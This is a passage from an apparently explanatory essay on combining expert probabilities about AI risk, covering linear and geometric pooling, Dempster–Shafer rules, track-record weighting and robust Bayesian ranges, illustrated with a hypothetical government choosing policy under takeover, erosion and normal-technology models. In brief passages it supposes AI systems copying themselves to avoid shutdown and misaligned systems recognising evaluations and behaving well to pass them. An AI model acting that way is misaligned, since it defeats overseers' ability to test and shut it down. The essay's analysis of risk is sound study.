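For two equally weighted advisers, the pooled odds are the square root of the product of their odds. With more than two models, the pool takes the square root of the product of the advisers' probabilities for each model, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

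Suppose one adviser gives the takeover model zero credence and another gives it 25%. Both divide the rest between erosion and normal technology in the ratio 1 to 2, as in the original example. If the government averages their credences, takeover gets 12.5%, which is above the threshold of about 11.8%, so the government should choose Restrict. If it pools them geometrically, takeover gets zero, because zero times anything is zero, so the government should choose Spread. The geometric pool would still be zero if 99 advisers said 25% and only one said zero.

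If every model gets zero credence from at least one expert, the geometric pool is undefined. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) therefore restricts geometric pools to people who give every possibility some probability, which is Cromwell's rule again. But a very small probability has almost the same effect as a zero. The table uses invented numbers to show the effect of varying the first adviser's credence while the second's stays at 25%.

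| First adviser | Average | Best policy | Geometric pool | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 12.5% | Restrict | 0% | Spread |
| One in a million | 12.5% | Restrict | 0.06% | Spread |
| 0.1% | 12.6% | Restrict | 1.8% | Spread |
| 1% | 13.0% | Restrict | 5.5% | Mix |
| 10% | 17.5% | Restrict | 16.1% | Restrict |

Bates changed survey answers of 0% to 1% before analysing them. An analyst who did that here would recommend Mix, but one who changed the zero to 0.1% would recommend Spread. The average has the opposite weakness, since it is almost the same whether the first adviser said 1% or one in a million.

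### What each pool preserves

A linear pool sets the probability of each claim using only the probabilities that the advisers give that claim. If they all give it the same probability, the pool does too. Dietrich and List report a theorem that, when there are at least three possibilities, linear pools are the only pooling methods that treat claims separately in this way and also adopt any opinion the whole group shares.

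Geometric pooling can change a probability on which all the experts agree. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) gives the example of two people who both think there is a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. The chance of no rain is 52% in the geometric pool of their probabilities.

The effect can be much larger. Suppose two advisers both give takeover 10%. One gives erosion 85% and normal technology 5%, and the other gives erosion 5% and normal technology 85%. The geometric pool gives takeover 19.5%, because it gives less weight to the models they disagree about, and the government should choose Restrict. If someone had asked the advisers only whether the takeover model was true, the geometric pool would have given 10%. The linear pool gives 10% either way, and Mix is the best policy.

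Geometric pools have a different advantage, which is that they are *externally Bayesian*. Pooling the advisers' probabilities and then updating on shared evidence gives the same result as letting each adviser update first and then pooling. Averaging lacks this property. Suppose two advisers give takeover probabilities of 5% and 30%, and then the quiet years pass, with the same Bayes factor of 5 against takeover as before. If the government averages first, it gets 17.5%, which the evidence lowers to 4.1%, and Spread is best. If the advisers update first, they arrive at 1.0% and 7.9%, which average to 4.5%, and Mix is best.

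The geometric pool gives 2.9% in either order. The evidence divides both advisers' odds by 5, and since their weights add up to 1, it also divides the pooled odds by exactly 5. Dietrich and List point out that if the order mattered, someone could influence the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose information. In the example, an official who preferred Mix could delay convening the advisers until after the quiet years.

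According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), if every expert rules out the same model, a geometric pool of their probabilities leaves the odds among the remaining models unchanged. A linear pool generally changes them.

No formula has the advantages of both pools. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no pool can be externally Bayesian and also give the same answer whether people pool the parts of a claim or the whole. It adds that Lindley, among others, thought this less troubling than it sounds, because a pooled probability is nobody's belief and doesn't have to behave like one. This is fair if the pool only summarizes opinions, but a government that acts on the pooled figure treats it as its own belief.

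When it uses a linear pool, the government should average each adviser's final estimate for each policy, not the credences and conditional risks behind it. Anna, from the first section, gave the takeover model 10% credence and a 40% chance of catastrophe if true, while Ben gave it 80% and 5%. Both put the risk from takeover at 4%. Averaging their credences gives 45%, and averaging their conditional risks gives 22.5%. Multiplying those averages gives a risk of 10.1%, which neither of them believes.

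### Eight weeks of argument between skeptics and worriers

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them look for the source of the disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an "adversarial collaboration" in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

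Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other group, during which they had to summarize each other's views. They also proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk by 2100.

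At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk, not because of the skeptics' arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a survey at the end, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group described them itself. The gap also wasn't mainly about how capable AI will become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

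The concerned participants and the skeptics disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The two groups' estimates of the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned participants and 30% for the skeptics.

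These differences came from different starting points. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans had often driven less intelligent species to extinction, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Their disagreement resembles the conflict between the takeover and normal-technology models and supports Field's finding that people disagree because their whole models differ.

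The study is small, and the organisers chose participants because they disagreed, so it doesn't show how opinion is distributed among experts. The estimates are also old. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities or harmful power-seeking would change their minds, and they gave their estimates three years before the Hugging Face attack.

### Pooling the two groups

With equal weights, the initial medians of 0.10% and 25% have an average of about 12.6% and a geometric pool of about 1.8%. By the end of the project, the average was 10.1% and the geometric pool was 1.7%. The choice of pooling method changed the initial result about sevenfold, far more than eight weeks of argument changed either result.

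As with Bates's survey, a government minimizing expected loss needs the average probability. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends this average to anyone who wants to trust the experts but doesn't know which of them to trust. If the government thinks the two groups are equally likely to have the right model, it is in that position and should use the 12.6%.

Geometric pools make more sense when experts share a model and differ because each misestimates the same quantity. They have often been more accurate than plain averages on geopolitical forecasting questions. But those questions usually have answers within months, and the forecasters probably have much more in common than the skeptics and the concerned participants did.

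The choice of pool also depends on how forecasts are scored. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a proof by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden that each proper scoring rule, which rewards honest forecasts, has a matching pool. The linear pool matches the Brier score, and the geometric pool matches the logarithmic score. An expert who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score if it happens, and giving her a veto amounts to assuming she had good reason to take that risk.

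When experts hold different models, the average of their estimates seems the better default for choosing between policies, though the highest estimates dominate it. The initial average of 12.6% is almost exactly half of the concerned group's figure, and it would have been 12.5% if the skeptics had said one in a billion. The choice of panel members and the weight each receives are therefore very important.

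One skeptic initially gave an answer of one in a billion. Using that answer instead of 0.1% would have nearly halved the pooled odds in a geometric pool of all 22 people, but it would have changed the result of a linear pool by less than 0.005 percentage points.

### Belief and plausibility

Both pools start from one probability per expert. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know. Lohn recommends *Dempster–Shafer theory*, which keeps the evidence for a claim separate from the evidence against it. The *belief* in a claim is the weight of the evidence for it. Its *plausibility* is one minus the weight of the evidence against it.

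Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because you know of only two blank sides. If you had to give a probability, you might say 1/3, since one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

An expert's opinion then becomes a triplet of certainty for, certainty against and ignorance, which add up to 1. For the die it is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Lohn calculates the probability by dividing the certainty for by the sum of the certainties for and against. An expert who claims to know a lot and puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% might have the triplet [0.25, 0.75, 0], which gives catastrophe a plausibility of 25%. An expert who claims to know almost nothing might have [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which gives the same probability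 but a plausibility of 99.7%.

Lohn shows that the skeptics and the concerned group could have had the same belief in catastrophe. If their triplets of belief in catastrophe, belief against it and uncertainty were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], their probabilities would be 0.1% and 25%, and they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn grants that the groups' stated reasons suggest otherwise, and neither group was asked for triplets.

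An expert with the triplet [0.15, 0, 0.85] has slight evidence for catastrophe, none against it and a great deal of ignorance, yet the formula for the probability of catastrophe gives 100%.

### Combining two experts at 15% and 20%

To combine two triplets, Lohn multiplies each part of one by each part of the other. When two parts are compatible, their product counts towards what they jointly support, so certainty of catastrophe combined with ignorance counts towards catastrophe. The product of one expert's certainty of catastrophe and the other's certainty of the opposite counts as *conflict*.

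Suppose one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while another assigns 20% and 80%. Multiplying their weights gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so the belief in catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or about 0.042. *Yager's rule* treats the conflict as ignorance, so the belief in catastrophe stays at 0.03 and its plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32.

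The results depend heavily on how an analyst interprets the original 15% and 20%:

| Reading of the two experts | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The rest is ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |

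Lohn suggests that policymakers keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the risk. This would help distinguish an expert who has studied the takeover model and found it weak from one who has never considered it, since both might now give a probability of 5%.

It is less clear what the government should do with the answers. If Yager's result were about the takeover model, the belief of 3% would favour Spread and the plausibility of 32% would favour Restrict. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has criticised belief functions partly for this reason. Pearl argues that they measure how probable it is that the evidence proves a claim, rather than how probable the claim is, and that they are a poor basis for decisions. Lohn cites Pearl's warning that belief and plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on a probability. Pearl's criticism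 seems right for AI risk, and so does the praise Lohn also quotes, in which Pearl calls belief functions "a rich language for describing the evidence gathered".

Lohn acknowledges other limits of the theory. No combination rule is always preferable, and different rules can give strange and varied results, which Lohn calls an important shortcoming. Experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable", and they have had more practice with probabilities than with this theory. Lohn replies that the main purpose is to think and communicate clearly about risk, and that accuracy comes second.

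### Zadeh's example and the return of the zero

The best-known strange result of Dempster's rule comes from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. As *Zadeh Example* retells it, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure of concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The rule combines these judgements into certainty that the patient has a tumour.

Dempster's rule for combining judgements can make a government certain of a threat model that both of its experts thought very unlikely. Suppose one expert gives takeover 99%, erosion 1% and normal technology zero, and another gives normal technology 99%, erosion 1% and takeover zero. The rule multiplies the experts' weights, so erosion, the only model both consider possible, gets 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The other 0.9999 falls on pairs of incompatible models. The rule discards that weight as conflict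 and rescales erosion's 0.0001 to 1.

Suppose one expert gives takeover 99% and erosion 1%, while another gives normal technology 99% and erosion 1%. A linear pool gives takeover and normal technology 49.5% each. A geometric pool makes erosion certain, as Dempster's rule does, because it rules out any model to which either expert gives zero credence. Yager's rule assigns a belief of only 0.01% to erosion and treats the rest as ignorance.

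The two zeros cause the problem. If each expert moves 0.1 percentage points from her favourite model to the one she had ruled out, Dempster's rule gives erosion 4.8% and each of the other two models 47.6%. If the zeros stay but the analyst treats each expert as only 90% reliable, the belief in erosion is 1%.

Defenders of the theory make a similar point. *Zadeh Example* models the doctors' opinions differently and gets a realistic result from Dempster's rule. Another rule, which assumes only that at least one of the experts is right, gives the same result. That assumption suits experts who hold incompatible models, since they can't both be right.

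Tchamova and Dezert (2012), in *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination*, object that the rule can let one source determine the result. Suppose one expert rules out normal technology, puts 60% on takeover, and puts 40% on "takeover or erosion" without choosing between them. A second expert is 90% certain of normal technology and ignorant about the rest. Dempster's rule returns exactly the first expert's opinion, because that expert's zero for normal technology again overrides the second expert's 90%.

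### Experts who share their sources

Averaging two experts who both say 5% gives 5%. That may be too timid. If each started at 10% and then found separate evidence against takeover, the government has two pieces of evidence and should end up below 5%. Dietrich and List recommend multiplying in such cases. When two experts start from the same odds and their later evidence doesn't overlap:

combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ ÷ starting odds

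In the example, the combined odds are (1/19) × (1/19) ÷ (1/9), or about 0.025, which is a credence of 2.4%. At that credence, Spread is the best policy. If both experts had read the same report, multiplying would count it twice. The right credence would then be 5%, and Mix would be the best policy.

The formula also shows that Lohn's calculation depends on an unstated assumption about what the experts believed before they studied the question. Lohn explains the low result of 4.2% by saying that both experts provide evidence against catastrophe. That is true only if both started above 20%, and the exact figure requires that they started at even odds. If they started at 1%, their current credences of 15% and 20% reflect substantial evidence *for* catastrophe, and the formula combines them into a credence of about 81%. Experts' initial credences can therefore matter as much as their current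 ones.

Dempster's and Yager's rules also assume independent sources. Lohn recommends a geometric pool of the triplets for experts who have read the same articles, which keeps the result close to the original opinions. With both experts at 30% reliability, the geometric pool gives a belief in catastrophe of 0.052, compared with 0.078 under Dempster's rule.

Most real panels fall somewhere between fully shared and fully separate evidence, and Dietrich and List say that neither simple rule is then correct. Experts on AI risk probably share much of their evidence, since they read the same essays, study the same few companies' systems and talk to one another. Rosenberg and colleagues found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. They think this is probably because a trusted colleague's change of mind signals new information, though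 simple deference could produce the same pattern. Either way, if eleven experts would change their minds together, their judgements should count as fewer than eleven independent opinions.

An average of individual estimates also depends on whom the organisers invite. If the panel had contained 20 people who estimated 0.1% and 2 who estimated 25%, their average would have been 2.4% instead of 12.6%, although nobody's reasons would have changed. A government could reduce this problem by grouping experts by the model they hold and the sources they rely on, then weighting the groups, though it would still have to choose the weights.

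### Weights from track records

One way to weight experts' judgements is to favour experts whose earlier predictions came true. Elkin and Pettigrew describe two equally knowledgeable people at a horse race. One thought it very likely that a horse called Sugar had won the day before, and the other thought it very unlikely. When both learn that Sugar did win, the first person has shown better judgement and should get more weight.

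Howard Raiffa worked out how much more in 1968. Each person's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that the person gave to the evidence:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability given to the evidence

Changing the weights like this also makes the linear pool externally Bayesian. In the earlier example, the adviser at 5% gave the quiet years a probability of 0.48, and the adviser at 30% gave them 0.38. Their weights should therefore change from 50% each to about 56% and 44%. Averaging their updated credences with the new weights gives 4.1%, the same as pooling first and then updating. This is Bayesian model averaging with experts in place of models, and it has the same weakness when none of the experts is right.

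The two groups in the adversarial collaboration have limited track records. In the earlier tournament, in 2022, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected this in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. Todd compared more recent forecasts and also found that AI experts had underestimated progress less than superforecasters had. If the concerned group had given such progress twice as much probability as the skeptics did, its weight would rise from one half to two thirds, and the weighted average of the final medians would rise from 10.1% to 13.4%.

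This record may not carry over well to questions about AI risk. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that typically stayed open for about seven months, and several of the concerned participants also had good short-term records. Being right about mathematics is also weak evidence of being right about whether AI systems will seek power or how governments will respond.

Track records can distinguish between experts only where their models predict different things. One of the best cruxes Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether an independent evaluator would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Settling that question would be expected to narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. By 2030 the government will therefore know much more about which group forecasts AI progress better, but probably only a little more about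 which group is right about catastrophe.

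## Using a range of credences instead of one

An opinion pool combines credences into a single number, even when they differ 250-fold, as those of the skeptics and the concerned participants did. A government could keep the range instead. In *robust Bayes*, an analyst starts with a set of priors, updates each by Bayes' rule, and reports the lowest and highest results. If one policy is best across the whole range, the government can choose it without settling on an exact prior.

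Statisticians developed the method because people can't state their priors exactly. Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, trace it to work from 1952 and point out that even Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of modern Bayesian statistics, accepted that personal probabilities are vague. Research was most active from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, then slowed, mainly because new computational methods let statisticians fit more flexible models.

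### A prior with room for error

One important set of priors is the *epsilon-contamination class*, which James Berger and Mark Berliner studied in 1986. The analyst writes down a base prior and chooses a number *e* between 0 and 1 for how far it might be wrong. The set then contains every prior of the form

(1 − *e*) × base prior + *e* × any other prior

If the hypothetical government uses its original credences as the base prior and sets *e* to 0.1, its credence in takeover ranges from 9% to 19%. The base prior contributes nine tenths of the original 10%, and the other prior adds between 0 and 10 percentage points.

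Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict*, give formulas for the range after the evidence, which they credit to Peter Huber. Let *p* be the model's posterior probability under the base prior. Then:

lowest posterior = *p* ÷ (1 + *c* × *s*)

highest posterior = (*p* + *c* × *r*) ÷ (1 + *c* × *r*)

Here *c* is *e* ÷ (1 − *e*), and *r* is the likelihood of the evidence under the model divided by the evidence's average likelihood under the base prior. The quantity *s* is the same ratio for the rival model that predicted the evidence best.

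For the quiet years, *p* is 0.0217 and the average likelihood is 0.46. So *r* is 0.1 ÷ 0.46, or 0.217, and *s* is 0.5 ÷ 0.46, or 1.087. With *c* at 0.111, the credence in takeover ranges from 1.9% to 4.5%. Both ends are ordinary posterior probabilities that somebody could hold, unlike Lohn's belief and plausibility.

*Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) explains that, for a finite list of models, the most extreme priors put all the contamination on one model. The government therefore has only three priors to check. Putting the contamination on takeover gives the 4.5%, and putting it on either rival gives the 1.9%.

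Before the quiet years, the range included the 11.8% threshold, so the choice was between Mix and Restrict. The evidence from those years has ruled out Restrict. The range now includes the 4.3% threshold, so the choice is between Spread and Mix. Mix is only slightly better at the top of the range, where its expected risk is 4.94%, compared with 4.98% for Spread. At the bottom, Spread is better by at least 0.34 percentage points.

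### How the range depends on *e* and on the evidence

The table shows the effect of other values of *e*. The last column gives the Bayes factor against takeover that would make Spread the best policy under every prior in the set. The quiet years give a Bayes factor of 5. All the numbers are illustrative.

| *e* | Takeover before | Takeover after the quiet years | Best policies in the range | Bayes factor needed |
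|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.5% to 14.5% | 2.1% to 3.3% | Spread | 3.8 |
| 0.1 | 9% to 19% | 1.9% to 4.5% | Spread, Mix | 5.3 |
| 0.2 | 8% to 28% | 1.7% to 7.2% | Spread, Mix | 8.8 |
| 0.5 | 5% to 55% | 1.0% to 19.6% | All three | 27.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% to 99.1% | 0.02% to 95.7% | All three | about 2,500 |

With *e* at 0.1, the quiet years shrink the range from 10 percentage points to 2.5, but the odds at the top are still 2.4 times the odds at the bottom because the evidence divides both by 5. More evidence helps by moving the whole range past a threshold. A second quiet period would raise the combined Bayes factor to 7.7 and lower the range to between 1.3% and 3.0%, where Spread is always best.

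Al-Labadi and Evans study a class of inferences that are robust when the evidence agrees reasonably well with the base prior, but may not be when the two conflict. The range of credences is similarly sensitive to conflict. Suppose the base prior gives takeover a credence of 0.1%, and the government then observes something 1,000 times as probable under takeover as under its rivals. With *e* at 0.1, the range widens from 0.09–10.09% to 47–99%. This wide range causes no difficulty because Restrict is the best policy throughout it, whereas the narrow range after the quiet years doesn't settle which policy is best.

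The value of *e* is a judgement, and it affects which policy is best. After the quiet years, Spread is best under every prior in the range if *e* is below about 9.1%. Above that, Mix is best under some priors, and above one third, Restrict is also best under some. Nobody could defend choosing 10% over 9%, so the government would do better to publish those two break-even values and let critics judge whether its prior could be that far wrong.

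### Models that start at zero

Contamination partly repairs a base prior that breaks Cromwell's rule. Suppose an adviser has given takeover zero credence and divided its 10% between the other two models. With *e* at 0.1, takeover's credence still ranges from zero to 10%, because one of the allowed priors puts all the contamination on takeover. The top of every listed model's range is therefore at least *e*, whatever credence the adviser gave that model.

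The bottom of the range is still zero, and no evidence can raise it. After two independent observations, each 1,000 times as probable under takeover as under the other models, the range would run from zero to more than 99.9%. The government would know that the width of the range was due to the adviser's zero, but it would have no useful estimate. It can avoid this by allowing only contaminating priors that give every model at least 1%. The credence in takeover would then start at 0.1% or more and, after the same two observations, reach about 99.9% or higher under every prior.

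Other sets can include priors that give a model zero credence even when the base prior does not. The *total variation* class contains every prior that differs from the base prior by at most a fixed amount for any claim. If that amount is 10 percentage points, the credence in takeover ranges from zero to 20%. A *density ratio* class instead limits how far the odds between any two claims can differ from those in the base prior. If they can be up to three times higher or lower, the credence in takeover ranges from 3.6% to 25%, and from 0.7% to 6.3% after the quiet years. This class seems better for threat models because it never turns a positive credence into zero, but a model with zero credence in the base prior stays at zero.

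None of these sets helps with a model missing from the list. Contamination can move credence to the catch-all, but the catch-all still has no definite likelihood.

### Sets that are too wide to learn

A more cautious government might set *e* to 1 and admit every prior. Its credence in takeover would then range from zero to 1, and evidence would not narrow that range, which philosophers call *belief inertia*. Updating leaves priors of zero and 1 unchanged, and for every credence in between, some prior leads to exactly that posterior.

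Peter Walley, whose 1991 book is a standard work on sets of probabilities, was not troubled by it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), he thought a completely empty conclusion was appropriate for someone who had assumed nothing. He also noted that nearly empty priors can still lead to reasonable conclusions. But they may do so very slowly. In the last row of the table, for example, the government would need a Bayes factor of about 2,500 to be sure of choosing Spread.

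Philosophers disagree about how widespread belief inertia is. Some think the set should contain every credence function compatible with the evidence. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that this requirement makes inertia a general problem. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it. The contamination class avoids it whenever *e* is below 1, but only because the analyst has excluded some priors by choosing a base prior and a value of *e*.

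One proposed repair discards priors that predicted the evidence badly. Suppose the government starts with every prior, then drops those that gave the quiet years less than half the highest probability that any prior gave them. That highest probability is 50%, from priors that rule out takeover, so only priors that put at most 62.5% on takeover remain. After updating, the government's credence in takeover ranges from zero to 25% instead of zero to 100%. The government has learned something, but it had to choose the cut-off, and a prior can predict badly through bad luck.

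### Evidence that widens the range

Evidence can also widen a range whatever the evidence turns out to be. Suppose the government is confident its credence in takeover should be exactly 10%. Evaluators then test an AI system. Under the erosion and normal-technology models, the system has a 50% chance of passing. Under the takeover model, its chance might be only 10%, because the test catches misaligned systems, or 90%, because misaligned systems recognize the test and behave well. The government has no idea which, so it allows for any chance from 10% to 90%.

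Whether the system passes or fails the test, the credence in takeover could be anywhere from 2.2% to 16.7%. Mix was the best policy before the test, but afterwards each of the three policies is best somewhere in that range.

This effect is called *dilation*. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) point out in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* that it conflicts with the familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. A government that always guarded against the worst credence in its range would choose Restrict after either test result. Its expected risk would be 6.4%, compared with 6.1% for Mix without the test, so it would be better off refusing the free test.

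The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a sign that something is wrong with imprecise credences. If the government knows today that it will have the wide range tomorrow, he would ask why it doesn't adopt that range now. The usual defence is that the range leaves out part of what the government believes. For example, the prior with a 90% pass rate under takeover gives takeover a probability of 16.7% after a pass and 2.2% after a failure, which average to 10% when weighted by the chance of each result. The prior with a 10% pass rate reverses these figures. The test is therefore informative under each prior, but a pass makes takeover more likely under the first and less likely under the second.

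That defence seems right, and it implies that the government should find out how misaligned systems behave on the test before relying on the result. But it doesn't make the wide range any easier to act on.

*Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) proves that, under ordinary updating, no test with a finite number of possible results can move both ends of the range inwards whatever the result. The paper also explores other updating rules that make this possible. But *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) argues that anyone who uses a set of probabilities has to choose an updating rule, and that this choice can't be separated from assumptions about how some of the information came to be missing.

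### Wrong likelihoods and neighbourhoods of models

Most work on robust Bayes varies the prior and takes the likelihoods as known, so it doesn't protect against wrong likelihoods. In the example of the fair coin and the two wrong models, suppose the observer starts with even odds between the 80% and 20% models and sets *e* to 0.1, so her prior for each runs from 45% to 55%. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, her credence in the 80% model is about 99.9999% at both ends of the range, so the conclusion looks robust even though the two models are equally wrong.

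An alternative to tempering the likelihoods is to use a set of them alongside the set of priors. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (2013) describes combining every prior with every likelihood. Suppose the government keeps its exact 10% prior but thinks the likelihood of the quiet years under takeover could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. Its credence in takeover then runs from 1.1% to 5.3%, a wider range than contaminating the prior produced. If it also contaminates the prior, the range is 1.0% to 10.5%. If misalignment might show only in later systems, so that the likelihood could be as high as 0.5, the top of the range stays at 19%, where it was before the quiet years.

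These sets can also become too large to be useful. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* considers priors over infinitely many possibilities. If the analyst fixes only a finite number of their features, her conclusions can become extremely sensitive to the rest. A list of three models with fixed likelihoods avoids this problem by leaving out most of what could happen. Jewson adds that formal analyses of changes to the model itself are rare. One difficulty is that different models often have no equivalent parameters, which makes their posteriors hard to compare.

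Watson and Holmes avoid specifying all these sets. They start from the posterior that the analyst has already calculated and consider every distribution within a certain Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. They then look for the one that makes a policy look worst. It has a simple form:

worst-case credence ∝ posterior credence × exp(*λ* × loss)

The number *λ* grows with the size of the neighbourhood. The formula shifts credence towards the models under which the policy does badly, and a larger neighbourhood allows a larger shift.

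To compare two policies, the analyst uses the difference between their losses. After the quiet years, Spread is better than Mix for every set of credences within a divergence of about 0.008 of the government's posterior. Beyond that distance, Mix is better for some sets of credences. A divergence of 0.008 is about the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 56% of the time, so the case for Spread is fragile. The government can report this break-even distance in the same way as the break-even values of *e*.

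The neighbourhood has two weaknesses. The first is that the formula multiplies each posterior credence, so a model with zero credence stays at zero however large the neighbourhood is. *Some comments about James Watson's and Chris Holmes' "Approximate Models and Robust Decisions"* (2016) describes the second. When a large dataset has concentrated the posterior on one answer, a neighbourhood of fixed size contains hardly any alternatives, so the result may look robust even when the model is badly wrong. After the 55 heads, a neighbourhood of size 0.008 would raise the credence in the 20% model only to about 0.13%. The neighbourhood has to be much larger when the likelihoods are doubtful, and the data can't be used to work out how much larger.

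### The case for imprecise credences

So far, we have used the range to check a prior that nobody can state exactly. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that even someone with unlimited time and intelligence should sometimes have an *imprecise credence*, meaning a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

James Joyce distinguishes the balance of the evidence from its weight. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses should give heads a 50% chance. Someone who knows nothing about another coin has no reason to favour either side, so she might also say 50%. The numbers are the same, but the first rests on a lot of evidence and the second on none. Joyce would assign heads exactly 50% for the first coin and the whole range from zero to 100% for the second. The government's 10% for takeover is more like the second case, because the government has no record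 of similar events to count.

Defenders of single probabilities answer that the difference shows up in how people learn. One more toss hardly changes the credence about the familiar coin but can greatly change the credence about the unfamiliar one. This is true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin, as many people do. Daniel Ellsberg described a similar preference. An urn contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, which suggests that they think red is more probable. But they also prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability for blue fits both choices, but a range can. The probability of red is exactly 1/3 and that of "blue or yellow" is exactly 2/3, while the probability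 of blue could be anywhere from zero to 2/3, so someone who dislikes unknown odds will prefer the bets on red and on "blue or yellow".

Sets can also preserve disagreement that a pool removes. Suppose two advisers each think that a cyberattack and a market crash are independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. In the linear pool, the probability of both events is 5/18, more than the 1/4 that independence would imply, so the pooled opinion, unlike a set containing both opinions, includes a connection between the events that neither adviser believes in.

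The width of a range doesn't reliably measure ignorance, though. If one trustworthy witness says that a coin favours heads and another says that it favours tails, the range is wide because the evidence conflicts, not because it is scarce. The range can also widen after the government learns something, which is called dilation.

### Elga's two bets

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences, because no good rule connects such credences to action. He imagines two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, offered one immediately after the other:

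- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. Someone with a single credence in rain will always take at least one, because A is worth taking below 60% and B above 40%. But if her credence runs from 10% to 80%, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so it seems that she may refuse each of them. If she refuses both, she has turned down a certain $5. A government could make the same mistake by refusing one safety measure because takeover might be improbable and another because it might be probable, when the two together would have reduced its risk under every model.

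Elga considers several ways she could avoid the problem and rejects them all. She could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 45%, but she would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, and her evidence was supposed to be too vague to justify an exact value. The midpoint also depends on how wide the range is. After the quiet years, it would favour Spread if *e* were 0.1 and Mix if *e* were 0.2. She could narrow her range after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet gives her no evidence about the weather. Or she could plan to take Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga objects that, if she cares only about money, Bet B offers her the same thing whether or not she has refused Bet A, so her earlier choice shouldn't affect whether she takes it.

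Some of Elga's critics found a rule that he had wrongly dismissed. Under this rule, a person thinks ahead and always chooses the option with the highest minimum expected value. She can foresee that if she takes Bet A, she will also take Bet B, because Bet A alone could lose money but the two together guarantee a gain. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B and win nothing. She therefore takes both. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepts that his argument doesn't rule out this rule, but notes that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information, as in the example of the free test.

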